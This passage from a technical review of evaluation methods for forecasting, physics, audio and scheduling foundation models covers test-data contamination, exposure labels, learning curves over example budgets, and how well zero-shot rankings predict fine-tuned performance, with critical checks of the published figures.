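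Using only the balanced training mixture would have cut the training runs to 160, and Chu and colleagues rely on that mixture alone for most of their analysis. The average errors of the three mixtures differ by less than 0.02 in every group of regimes. However, compared with the balanced mixture, the complex one lowered the error by 9.5 per cent for fast films with complex starting fields and raised it by 7.6 per cent for slow films with simple ones. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but they matter for deciding what data to train on, though not for choosing between finished models.

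The evaluation can also take less computing time. Mai and colleagues replaced the usual language model of 7 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion and got a similar ranking of the image models. For each image model, preparing the larger language model takes about 230 hours on an A100, a processor for training neural networks, and preparing the smaller one takes about 28, which they describe as an eightfold reduction. Testing the abilities separately adds about four hours each, or 56 for all 14, so the complete evaluation takes about 84 hours per image model. That is little more than a third of the usual time, though the separate tests now take up most of it. A developer who needs only three abilities could finish in about 40 hours.

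A pilot can show which conditions merit more detailed testing. Since the same equations tend to be difficult for all variants of a physics architecture, an evaluator could run the small variant on all eight equations first. The larger variants could then run on an easy equation, a hard one and the one closest to the intended use. The pilot should not be the only basis for choosing equations, because Poseidon's larger variants failed on Fisher–KPP, which is usually the easiest.

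Another option is to run a planned fraction of the combinations. Take three factors with two settings each: a familiar or new speed, a simple or complex starting field, and training from scratch or with pretraining. The full grid has eight combinations. Half of them are enough to give each setting two tests, and each pair of settings one:

| Speed | Starting field | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Simple | Pretrained |
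| Familiar | Complex | From scratch |
| New | Simple | From scratch |
| New | Complex | Pretrained |

Comparing the two pretrained rows with the two scratch rows estimates what pretraining adds, but the estimate is sound only if speed and complexity don't interact. The pretrained rows pair a familiar speed with a simple field and a new speed with a complex one, while the scratch rows have the other two pairings. Any extra difficulty from combining a new speed with a complex field would therefore look like an effect of pretraining. An evaluator who suspects such an interaction should run all eight combinations and save money by dropping a factor that the claim doesn't depend on.

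## Checking whether the test data are new to the model

An evaluator includes some cells in a grid to test a model on data it was not trained on. Chu and colleagues could call a film speed new because they had chosen the speeds in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining data are harder to check, since developers usually assemble them from many public sources and often describe them only in summary. Anyone who calls a test "zero-shot" or "cross-domain" therefore needs evidence for a claim about data they may not be able to inspect.

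### Four kinds of exposure

Exposure is any earlier contact between a model and the test data or similar data. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a forecasting model on the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, during the market crash of early 2020. The training data could overlap with this test in four ways.

| Kind of exposure | Example in the training data | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
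| The same observations | The S&P 500 in early 2020 | Memorised values |
| The same series at other dates | The S&P 500 up to 2019 | The usual behaviour of this index |
| Related series over the same dates | The German DAX index in early 2020 | The shape of a crash that hit both markets |
| The same kind of data from another source | Share prices from other countries and years | The usual behaviour of share prices |

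Training on the test observations, or on related series over the same dates, gives the model information about the test period that no real forecaster would have had. The measured error is then lower than the model would achieve in real forecasting. Knowledge of the index's past, or of share prices in general, is legitimate and useful. It is a problem only if the evaluator presents the result as evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar domain.

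### Overlap in published benchmarks

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used to train or test 22 forecasting models, in a version that runs to January 2026. They found 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers had used them for pretraining, for fine-tuning followed by a test on later dates, or only for zero-shot tests. Only about 24 of them (6 per cent) had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

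*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites this figure but describes the 401 as datasets used to evaluate the models. The count covers datasets in any role, including pretraining. A dataset that one developer trained on can still be new to another developer's model, so the figure does not show that 94 per cent of evaluations were contaminated. It does mean that very few datasets are available for a fair zero-shot comparison of all 22 models. For example, the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer pretrained on Australian Electricity Demand, while those of Chronos and TimesFM used it as a zero-shot test.

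Dataset names don't reliably show whether training and test data overlap. Meyer and colleagues found one electricity dataset under three names, and another that was a subset of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. They also found two collections of car-ride data that covered the same year and cited the same source, but one contained Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. Chronos was trained on solar power data from every US state, at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval tests only on solar power from Alabama, at four intervals from ten minutes to a week, and its copy came from a different repository. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and left the solar data out of training as a precaution.

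Ebrahim and colleagues also cite Meyer and colleagues for the claim that an overlap of 0.1 per cent can change the mean absolute percentage error (the average error as a percentage of the true value) by 8 to 29 points. Meyer and colleagues report these numbers in their appendix, but the numbers come from an experiment that Aksu and colleagues ran for GIFT-Eval. The experiment compared an existing Moirai model, whose pretraining data contained 0.1 per cent of the test data, with a new version pretrained without any overlap. Averaging the published results over three model sizes and four test datasets reproduces the figures.

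| Forecast length | Error with overlap | Error without overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Medium | 59% | 74% | 15 points |
| Long | 96% | 125% | 29 points |

The difference also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small model to 34 for the large one, which fits the idea that larger models memorise more.

The averages are less reliable than they look, though. The large model's long forecasts of one hourly traffic dataset account for 10 of the 29 points, and on medium-length forecasts of taxi traffic, all three exposed models did worse than the clean ones. Twelve numbers for one dataset exactly repeat those for another, probably because of a copying error, but leaving out the repeats only changes the three differences to 8, 17 and 30 points. The overlap also may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions had different pretraining data.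 The experiment is good evidence that a small overlap can matter a lot, but nobody should use its 8 to 29 points to correct the results of other models.

Accidental overlaps have produced similar gaps. In one published benchmark, three test datasets were in the pretraining data of some of the models. Meyer and colleagues report that the exposed models had an advantage in mean squared error of 47 to 184 per cent on these datasets, while the best foundation model's advantage on the others was 0.3 to 14 per cent. They describe the advantage as a lower error, but an error can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the percentages probably measure how much higher the other models' errors were.

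### Related series over the same dates

A model can also learn about the test period without training on the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on Madrid's public transport in 2024. Two versions of a model forecast metro journeys without training on any metro data. The first trained on bus, road and train journeys up to the start of the test period, and the second on the same series up to its end. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43 per cent. Almost all the training series were strongly correlated with metro journeys, so this is close to the largest effect one could expect.

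Meyer and colleagues then tried a much weaker signal. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, only seven of which were share indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the share indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the crash to December 2020. They trained each version ten times with different random starting values. Up to 1 May 2020, the version trained on the crash in other countries had an average error of about 190, compared with 217 for the other version, and it did better in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of the year the averages were almost identical, at 108.7 and 108.3.

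The extra observations made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. Meyer and colleagues expect large foundation models to be more susceptible, because these models can memorise more and their training data are more likely to include series correlated with the test series. This expectation is plausible, but the experiment covers one crash and one test series, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large the effect is in released models.

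Different sampling frequencies create a similar problem. Some developers treat hourly and daily versions of the same series as separate datasets, so they may train on one and test on the other. The daily series summarizes the hourly one, and Meyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat the two as dependent.

### Testing on data newer than the model

A model can't have memorised events that happened after its training, so in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) started every test forecast on 1 January 2026. They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. The seven groups of series come from five domains, and anyone can download the data without registering.

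The table shows how much the best pretrained model in each group reduces MASE. The last column, calculated from the published errors, also includes the three models trained on the target data in the comparison.

| Group | Series | Against the best classical method | Against the best of all seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 28% | 11% |
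| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 17% | 17% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 12% | 5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 13% | 1% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | −11% | −11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 1% | 1% |

On electricity, the classical method Theta ranked first, but the leading pretrained models were not significantly different from it. On exchange rates, the tests found no significant differences among the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive rule. The pretrained models did best on Wikipedia, regardless of which competitors are included.

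Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series explained the gains. Seasonal strength did not, because the Wikipedia page-view series had almost no seasonality at the tested period, while the weather series had the most. Irregularity did not explain them either, since exchange rates were as irregular as page views but showed no gain.

Differences in pretraining data fitted the results better. Wikipedia page views make up most of the data behind Google's TimesFM, about 100 billion observations up to late 2023. To check whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. The two TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places ahead of the three Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places ahead on the other domains. Since all the models forecast the same series, TimesFM's larger lead on Wikipedia can't be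 due to those series being easier in general.

TimesFM's advantage on page views could still come from its architecture, which may suit series with sudden spikes whatever the training data. The comparison also assumes that Chronos trained on much less Wikipedia data, which is hard to confirm because developers disclose so little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the effect modest and treat the role of the training data as a hypothesis.

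On weekly page views, all six pretrained models beat the best classical method by 24 to 28 per cent, and TimesFM-3's error was only 3 per cent below that of Chronos-2. Most of the gain is therefore common to the pretrained models. Familiarity with Wikipedia may explain some of this shared gain, but comparing the two model families can only detect effects of familiarity that differ between them.

The release date of TimesFM-3 is also in doubt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model came out before 1 January 2026, but Ebrahim and colleagues date the release of TimesFM-3 to 31 August 2026. If the later date is right, the only evidence that the test data are new to TimesFM-3 is its documentation, which gives November 2023 as the end of its Wikipedia data. The main result doesn't depend on this model, because the older TimesFM beat the best classical method by 27 per cent on weekly page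 views.

### What each remedy controls

Later dates are one of several remedies, and each leaves some kind of exposure possible.

| Remedy | Same observations | Same series, other dates | Related series, same dates | Same kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates after all training data | Excluded | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| Held-out domain | Excluded if the training data are known | Excluded if the training data are known | Possible | Excluded if the training data are known |
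| Held-out region | Excluded if the training data are known | Excluded if the training data are known | Less likely | Possible |
| Newly collected data | Excluded if never published before | Possible | Possible unless the dates are also new | Possible |
| Simulated series | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Possible if training included simulations |
| Audit of the model | Weak warning | Weak warning | No warning | No warning |

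Meyer and colleagues propose testing all the models in a comparison only on observations from $t+1$ or later, where $t$ is the latest date in any model's training data. The evaluator then doesn't need to know which series the developers used, only when their data end. However, this leaves a short test period. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only eight months of data for their monthly forecasts, where the usual horizon is 18 months. A fixed test set also stops being new once developers can train on it, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi released programs that download the data again instead of a fixed copy.

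Ebrahim and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 101 macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA, a classical method that selects its own settings, had a mean MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test rules out memorised test values, but the model may still have seen the earlier history of these series, since such data are public.

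**Held-out domains and regions.** An evaluator has to know what the training data contain to hold out a domain. Even then, common causes can connect the held-out domain to the training data. For example, the weather affects both solar power and electricity demand, so a model trained on weather records from the test period may have learned something about both.

For satellite images, evaluators usually hold out a region. To test a crop-mapping model, they might train on fields in Iowa, choose settings on fields in Minnesota and test on fields in California. A random split within one state would put neighbouring fields, which share weather and soil, in both the training and the test data. But the regional split applies only to fine-tuning unless the pretraining images also leave out California. A new region also has a different mix of crops, so a drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar land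 or unfamiliar crops. Tests on medical data have the same difficulty when a new hospital also has new equipment, and a haematology study described later cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of a change of scanner.

**Newly collected data.** The TIME benchmark has 98 test cases. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that TIME's creators collected and organised the data after the release of the six models the study examines. This makes direct overlap unlikely for those models, but not necessarily for later ones. A newly assembled dataset can also contain old observations, so an evaluator still needs to check the dates within each series.

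**Simulated series.** Ebrahim and colleagues generated their own test data from nine known processes. These included simple autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the previous one, as well as seasonal series, a sudden change of level, growth that levels off, and irregular demand. They used four series lengths, from 24 to 200 steps, and 200 series for each combination, which gives 9 × 4 × 200 = 7,200 series. They fixed the processes, methods and main tests before producing any forecasts. For each of the 36 combinations, they compared a method's average error with that of the best method. The worst ratio for method $m$ is

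$$R(m)=\max_{s}\frac{\text{MASE}(m,s)}{\min_{m'}\text{MASE}(m',s)} ,$$

where $s$ runs over the combinations. A value of 1.31 means that the method's error was never more than 31 per cent above the best.

| Method | Type | Worst ratio over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Foundation model | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 2.18 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Classical | 2.22 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 2.24 |
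| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Foundation model | 3.06 |
| AutoETS | Classical | 3.50 |
| Theta | Classical | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | Classical | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was therefore the safest choice for short forecasts, even though it had the lowest error in only 16 of the 36 combinations. Automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate on one of the seasonal processes when it had at least four full cycles of data. Its worst result came with only two cycles, too few for it to fit a seasonal pattern. Excluding those cases, its worst ratio was 1.62.

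Part of TimesFM-3's lead also depends on the error used as the ratio's denominator. In the two-cycle case that produced ARIMA's worst ratio, the best method was the seasonal naive rule, which was given the true season length. In a later version with varied parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves. The smallest worst ratio among the classical methods fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55. ARIMA's error in its worst case had not changed, but the naive rule had become much worse, so the denominator was larger.

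TimesFM-3 was safe only on shorter forecasts. At steps 25 to 48, excluding the process that levels off, its worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA. On the process that levels off, with the longest history, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, while the true series stayed near 200.

Simulation guarantees that the series are new, but TimesFM-3 was trained partly on undocumented synthetic data, which may include series from the same processes. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was about 4 to 6 per cent larger on processes that no classical method describes correctly. Training on similar processes could explain this, but so could ARIMA's use of the wrong model.

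Results on simulated data may also not carry over to real data. For each of 1,000 real monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to try to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

**Audits of the model.** Li and colleagues look for signs of exposure in the way a model learns. Low error alone proves little, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. Their method, TSFMAudit, briefly fine-tunes the model on the suspect dataset. If $\ell_0$ is the loss (the training error) at the start, $\ell_t$ the loss after $t$ passes through the data and $w_t$ the distance that the model's main parameters have moved, the adaptation efficiency is approximately

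$$a_t=\frac{(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t} .$$

Suppose two models both reduce their loss by 20 per cent, but the parameters of one move by 0.5 and those of the other by 2. Dividing the loss reduction by the parameter movement gives efficiencies of 0.4 and 0.1. A model already familiar with the data should need less change to improve. Since easy data also allow fast improvement, TSFMAudit compares the model with four reference methods that have had no pretraining on time series. A simple classifier turns the differences into a score. Li and colleagues then set the threshold high enough to flag none of the clean datasets in a validation set.

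The method beat ten alternatives but is a weak detector. Its best balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on exposed datasets and its accuracy on clean ones, was 0.603, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The labels used to score it were also uncertain, because Li and colleagues had to infer from the developers' documentation which datasets were exposed.

On TIME, which they assumed to be clean, the method cleared 97.3 per cent of model-dataset pairs. They take this as support for the claim that TIME is fresh, but a detector that rarely flags anything would give the same result. If the method also cleared 97.3 per cent of the clean datasets in the main test, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it caught only about 23 per cent of the exposed ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but a clear result is only weak evidence that a dataset is new to the model.

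### Reporting overlapping test cases separately

Developers who know their training data can measure the effect of an overlap directly. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a forecasting model with the same design, both on the same real data and 10 million synthetic series. The zero-shot version added 4 million series made by mixing real ones and excluded all known overlaps with the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The extended version added 10 million mixed series, some made from datasets that appear in 23 of the benchmark's 97 test cases.

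The extended version had the best scores over all 97 cases. Wen and colleagues did not count this as a zero-shot result and flagged this in their tables and captions. They then removed the 23 overlapping cases and compared the versions on the other 74. The gap narrowed, and on CRPS the zero-shot version was slightly ahead. Much of the extended version's lead on the full benchmark must therefore have come from those 23 cases.

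They also tested both versions on TIME, where neither had seen any of the test cases. The extended version had a MASE of 0.660, against 0.669 for the other version, and a CRPS of 0.549 against 0.556. These differences are about 1 per cent, but the confidence intervals exclude equal performance. The larger training set therefore seems to have brought a small real benefit as well as an inflated score. The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from more series or more varied ones, because both changed together.

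Removing the overlapping cases also changes the mix of domains, so evaluators should report results separately for all cases, the clean cases and the overlapping cases, and compare the same models on each set.

### Labelling each dataset

An evaluator can use one of four labels to record what is known about a model's exposure to a dataset. Each label applies to one model and one dataset, because the same data can be new to one model and familiar to another.

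1. List the model's pretraining and fine-tuning data, with their sources and end dates, and note its release date. Include synthetic series and any series made by mixing or altering real ones.
2. Trace the test dataset to its original provider. Compare the values themselves with the training data, allowing for changes of name, scale, sampling frequency and start date.
3. Label the dataset **seen** if the test observations appear in the training data in any form.
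4. Otherwise, label it **related** if the training data contain the same series at other dates, series that moved with it during the test period, or the same kind of data. Write down which of these applies.
5. Label it **new** only if the documentation is complete enough to exclude all of them.
6. Label everything else **unknown**.

The examples below apply these rules to models from the studies above.

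| Model and test data | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos on hourly solar power in Alabama | Seen, unless a comparison of values shows otherwise | It trained on hourly solar power from every state |
| TimesFM-2.5 on Wikipedia page views in 2026 | Related | It trained on earlier page views |
| VisionTS on electricity demand | New | It pretrained on photographs, not time series |
| TimesFM-3 on a simulated process | Unknown | Its synthetic training data are undocumented |

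A comparison of several models should base its zero-shot ranking only on datasets that none of them has seen. It should report results on related and unknown datasets in separate rows, so that readers can check whether a model's lead disappears on the unseen datasets.

When the developer doesn't disclose the training data, the default label is "unknown". The evaluator can ask the developer about specific datasets and search the paper, its appendix and any published code, which is how Meyer and colleagues traced many of their datasets. If the answer is still unclear, it is best to test on observations recorded after the model's release. The model can't have trained on them or on related series from the same dates. But it may have trained on years of earlier data from the same source, so the label should stay "unknown", with a note that the test values are new. A good result on this test supports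 the claim that the model can forecast this kind of data, but not that it has transferred to a new domain.

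## Separating zero-shot skill from the gain of a few examples

Once an evaluator knows which data are new to a model, the next step is to measure how well the model handles them without examples and how much a few labelled examples add. A single score after adaptation combines the two. A model that scores 0.80 with 50 examples may have scored 0.79 with none, or an untrained model may also reach 0.80 with the same 50 examples.

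### Measuring at several budgets

The evaluator plots a learning curve of scores at increasing numbers of examples, such as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per class, and then with all the available data. A zero-shot test gives the starting point, and each of three trained versions has its own curve.

| Version | What learns from the examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | What can the model already do? |
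| Frozen model with a small trained head | A simple classifier on top of the model's output | Does the output already contain the needed information? |
| Fine-tuned model | Some or all of the pretrained parameters | How far can the model improve by changing itself? |
| From-scratch baseline | All parameters, from random starting values | What do the examples teach without pretraining? |

If $S(n)$ is the score with $n$ examples, where higher is better, the two gains of interest are

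$$G_0(n)=S_{\text{adapted}}(n)-S(0),\qquad G_{\text{scratch}}(n)=S_{\text{adapted}}(n)-S_{\text{scratch}}(n) .$$

For an error measure, the order of subtraction is reversed so that a positive gain still means an improvement. $G_0$ measures how much the examples help a pretrained model, and $G_{\text{scratch}}$ measures how much pretraining helps when the examples are already available. PretrainingGain, from the physics benchmark, is $G_{\text{scratch}}$ expressed as a percentage at one fixed amount of data.

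$G_{\text{scratch}}$ usually shrinks as the budget grows. The curves meet at the smallest tested $n$ at and above which the gap stays below a margin $\delta$ too small to matter to the user. An evaluator who tests only budgets of 10 and 50 examples can say only that the curves met somewhere between them.

With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picks. Each budget therefore needs several random draws, and each draw needs several training seeds. Four budgets, three trained versions, ten draws and three seeds make 360 training runs, though those that train only a small head take little compute.

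All versions should learn from the same draws. An unusually helpful draw then raises every score, and most of its effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one version from another. For versions $a$ and $b$, draw $k$ and $R$ seeds, the paired difference is

$$d_k=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl(S_a(k,r)-S_b(k,r)\bigr),$$

and the confidence interval comes from the spread of the $d_k$. Averaging over seeds first is important, because three runs on the same examples are not three independent tests.

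### Examples in the prompt and examples for fine-tuning

A user can also put the examples in the model's input. The parameters then stay the same, and the examples have no effect on the next request unless the user includes them again. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so its effect lasts across requests and can extend to unrelated tasks.

In *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning*, Yao, Jin and colleagues (2025) use examples in the input to predict how well forecasting models will perform after fine-tuning. They give TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, a table of past cases with known results and a new row to complete. Enlarging the table from 1,000 to 6,000 rows improved the predictions considerably, although TabPFN's parameters never changed.

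"Ten-shot" can therefore describe two different tests, and an evaluator should plot a separate curve for each. Both curves should use the same draws of examples. Tests with examples in the prompt should also vary the order of the examples and the wording around them, since both are part of the model's input. The curve for these tests may have to stop early because the model's context limits how many examples fit in the prompt.

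### Transfer between collections of infant cries

Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals*, tested whether audio models could tell what a crying baby needed from a seven-second clip. The labels are only what a caregiver believed at the time, and Wu found 349 groups of identical recordings whose labels differed between public collections.

Two of the four models, WavLM and wav2vec2, were trained on speech, and the other two, CLAP and AST, on general sounds. Wu froze each one and trained a simple classifier on its output. For comparison, Wu trained the same kind of classifier on 252 standard acoustic measurements, which require no pretrained model.

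The results form a transfer matrix, where $T_{ij}$ is the score of a classifier trained on collection $i$ and tested on held-out clips from collection $j$. The diagonal holds the in-domain results. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class and counts all classes equally. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the entries for two collections, where the task is to separate cries of pain or discomfort from the rest.

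| Model | Donateacry → Donateacry | CryClass → Donateacry | CryClass → CryClass | Donateacry → CryClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.422 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.561 |
| wav2vec2 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.736 | 0.590 |
| CLAP | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.829 | 0.597 |
| AST | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.798 | 0.637 |
| Acoustic measurements | 0.435 | 0.455 | 0.816 | 0.555 |

How well a classifier transfers between the two collections depends on the direction. With wav2vec2, the classifier trained on CryClass scored 0.786 on Donateacry, but the one trained on Donateacry scored 0.590 on CryClass. This difference of 0.196 is the largest asymmetry in the study, but part of it could arise because one set of test clips is harder. Comparing classifiers on the same clips avoids this problem. Training on the other collection lowered the score on CryClass clips by 0.146 and raised it on Donateacry clips by 0.215.

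Wu summarises each matrix with a negative-transfer ratio, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average off-diagonal score to the average diagonal score. It ranges from 0.194 to 0.345 across the five sets of features, so training on another collection was worse on average than training on the one being tested. The loss was statistically significant in 18 of the 30 off-diagonal entries. The exception in the table can't be seen from the ratio. When the test was on Donateacry, training on CryClass beat training on Donateacry for all five sets of features.

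CryClass has more training clips than Donateacry, 541 against 315, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Wu cut CryClass to 315 clips, training on it still beat training on Donateacry's own data by 0.10 to 0.20 for the three models tested. The evidence is thin, though, because none of the five original gains is statistically significant and the check used only three random subsets.

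Training jointly on the two collections, with a common set of labels, raised wav2vec2's score on CryClass from 0.736 to 0.800 and CLAP's from 0.829 to 0.911. On Donateacry, however, wav2vec2 scored 0.706 with joint training and 0.786 when trained on CryClass alone, although Wu writes that joint training was best in every case.

### From one example to several hundred

Wu then measured learning curves for wav2vec2 on CryClass. One version kept the model frozen and trained only the classifier. Another continued the pretraining on 4,537 unlabelled cry recordings before training a classifier. The last fine-tuned the model, at first by updating every parameter at a high learning rate. Even with all the training data, this gave scores of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38 with three random seeds, so Wu added a more stable version that froze part of the model and used a learning rate ten times lower.

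The scores below are averages over 20 draws of examples, or 10 for fine-tuning. The last column is the paired difference on the 10 draws that both versions used, with its 95 per cent interval.

| Examples per class | Frozen | Extra pretraining | Fine-tuned (stable) | Fine-tuned minus extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.467 | 0.401 | −0.052 (−0.124 to 0.020) |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.443 | −0.143 (−0.184 to −0.103) |
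| 10 | 0.668 | 0.617 | 0.493 | −0.125 (−0.172 to −0.079) |
| 50 | 0.707 | 0.658 | 0.688 | 0.022 (−0.009 to 0.053) |
| All 541 clips | 0.736 | 0.705 | 0.792 | |

With one example per class, Wu could not show a difference between the versions. The interval in the table includes zero, and so does the interval for the frozen model's score minus the score of the version with extra pretraining (−0.020 to 0.109). The choice of examples mattered more than the method. The frozen model's score had a standard deviation of 0.112 across draws of examples. Always guessing the more common class would score 0.388.

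At 5 and 10 examples, fine-tuning was clearly worse than extra pretraining with a trained classifier. At 50 it was slightly better, but the interval includes zero. Treating the three seeds on each draw as separate tests would have made the differences at 1 and 50 examples look significant, with intervals of −0.097 to −0.006 and 0.003 to 0.041.

Wu attributes the advantage over fine-tuning at 5 and 10 examples to extra pretraining, but it more likely comes from training only a small classifier, because the frozen model did at least as well without extra pretraining at every number of examples tested. With the full data, the model scored 0.705 with extra pretraining and 0.736 without it, although Wu claims in the abstract that extra pretraining helps mainly there. The extra pretraining took only 96 seconds, so a longer run might do better.

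This experiment has no zero-shot score, because wav2vec2 only turns sound into numbers and needs a classifier to name a class. The transfer matrix provides a substitute, the 0.590 that the classifier trained on Donateacry scored on CryClass without any CryClass labels. The frozen model's gain over that score is −0.079 with one example per class, 0.001 with five, 0.078 with ten and 0.117 with fifty. Training on ten clips from the target collection, five of each class, therefore worked about as well as training on 315 clips from another one. The ten clips may have been slightly more useful than that, because CryClass contains some re-encoded copies of Donateacry recordings, which could have inflated the 0.590.

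### When a model trained from scratch catches up

Wu's learning curves don't include a model trained from scratch. *CENTILE* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its test of a model that predicts how long jobs will run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The scheduler uses the predictions to let short jobs start early in gaps between large ones. Zhang and colleagues replayed two weeks of real jobs with each model's predictions and measured the average slowdown, roughly a job's waiting time plus running time, divided by its running time. A slowdown of 1 means no waiting.

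They pretrained one version on network traffic and on the processor use of cloud computers, data that contain no job durations. They then fine-tuned it on the last six hours, one day, two days or seven days of Fugaku's records, and trained an otherwise identical version from scratch on the same records. Another version kept the pretrained parameters unchanged and took only the scaling of the numbers from Fugaku, so its slowdown of 38.2 is close to a zero-shot result. The gains in the table are calculated from the published averages.

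| Target data | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain over scratch | Gain over the nearly zero-shot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 83.0 ± 36.0 | 35.9 ± 1.3 | 47.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 day | 43.7 ± 13.1 | 22.8 ± 2.3 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
| 2 days | 25.8 ± 1.2 | 24.6 ± 2.9 | 1.2 | 13.6 |
| 7 days | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 26.0 ± 1.5 | 0.0 | 12.2 |

With six hours of target data, pretraining made a very large difference, but training on those six hours improved the pretrained model very little. With two days of data, training on the target data helped, but pretraining no longer did. An evaluator who reported only the gain from pretraining, or only the gain from the target data, would have missed half of this pattern.

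The slowdown curves meet between one and two days. At two days, however, the pretrained version's predictions still had a quantile score about 35 per cent better. A user who only wants a good schedule can therefore stop relying on pretraining sooner than one who needs accurate predictions.

All versions could read the same history of each user's earlier jobs when they made a prediction. This separates the effect of information in the input from the effect of what the model learned in training. In another experiment, removing the history raised the slowdown from 20.0 to 126.9, so if one version had received a longer history, the comparison would have been weak evidence about pretraining.

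The ± figures cover only three random seeds. Each budget also uses only the most recent stretch of time, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different six hours. Wu's repeated draws measure that kind of variation. The equivalent for a time series would be repeating the experiment from several starting dates.

### Zero-shot rank as a guide to fine-tuned rank

Fine-tuning only the best zero-shot model takes less compute than fine-tuning every candidate. Yao and colleagues tested whether this shortcut works by fine-tuning ten forecasting models on each of ten datasets and comparing the resulting ranking with the zero-shot ranking.

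They measured agreement with a weighted version of Kendall's rank correlation. The ordinary version counts the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D} .$$

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The weighted version gives more weight to the models near the top. Averaged over the datasets, the correlation was 0.157 for short forecasts, 0.329 for medium ones and 0.279 for long ones. In the unweighted version, these values would mean that zero-shot results put only 58 to 66 per cent of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

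Yao and colleagues propose a better predictor, TimeTic, which gives TabPFN a description of each dataset and model along with past fine-tuning results. It reached 0.305, 0.429 and 0.319. That is a real improvement for short forecasts and a small one for long forecasts, but TimeTic still puts many pairs in the wrong order. In their "few-shot" tests, they limited the data for predicting the ranking to 100 stretches of each series, but the fine-tuning still used most of the dataset, so the results don't measure the effect of fine-tuning on a few examples.

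Some of the disagreement may come from the fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues used the same training settings for all ten models, and settings that suit one model can harm another, as Wu's failed first attempt shows. The safest use of a zero-shot ranking is to drop the models that do very badly and fine-tune several of the rest, including some that ranked in the middle.

### What adaptation costs elsewhere

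Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 kinds of artificial series, such as straight lines, waves, exponential growth and random noise. Most of these series are easy to forecast as accurately as their randomness allows. Yet three leading forecasting foundation models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, all underestimated exponential growth.

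All three also failed to use a second series that revealed the answer. It was a copy of the target, shifted so that its known past contained the 48 values the model had to forecast. On random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, adding the copy reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

Fine-tuning corrected some of these failures. Training on exponential series cut Chronos-2's percentage error on them by more than half. Training on noise and random walks with the shifted copy cut its error, measured relative to repeating the last value, by 24 per cent, so the architecture can use such information even though the zero-shot model mostly ignored it. But Ghoroghchian and colleagues report that the specialised versions got worse at other basic patterns. When they fine-tuned on all 28 kinds together, percentage error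 typically improved by less than 5 per cent.

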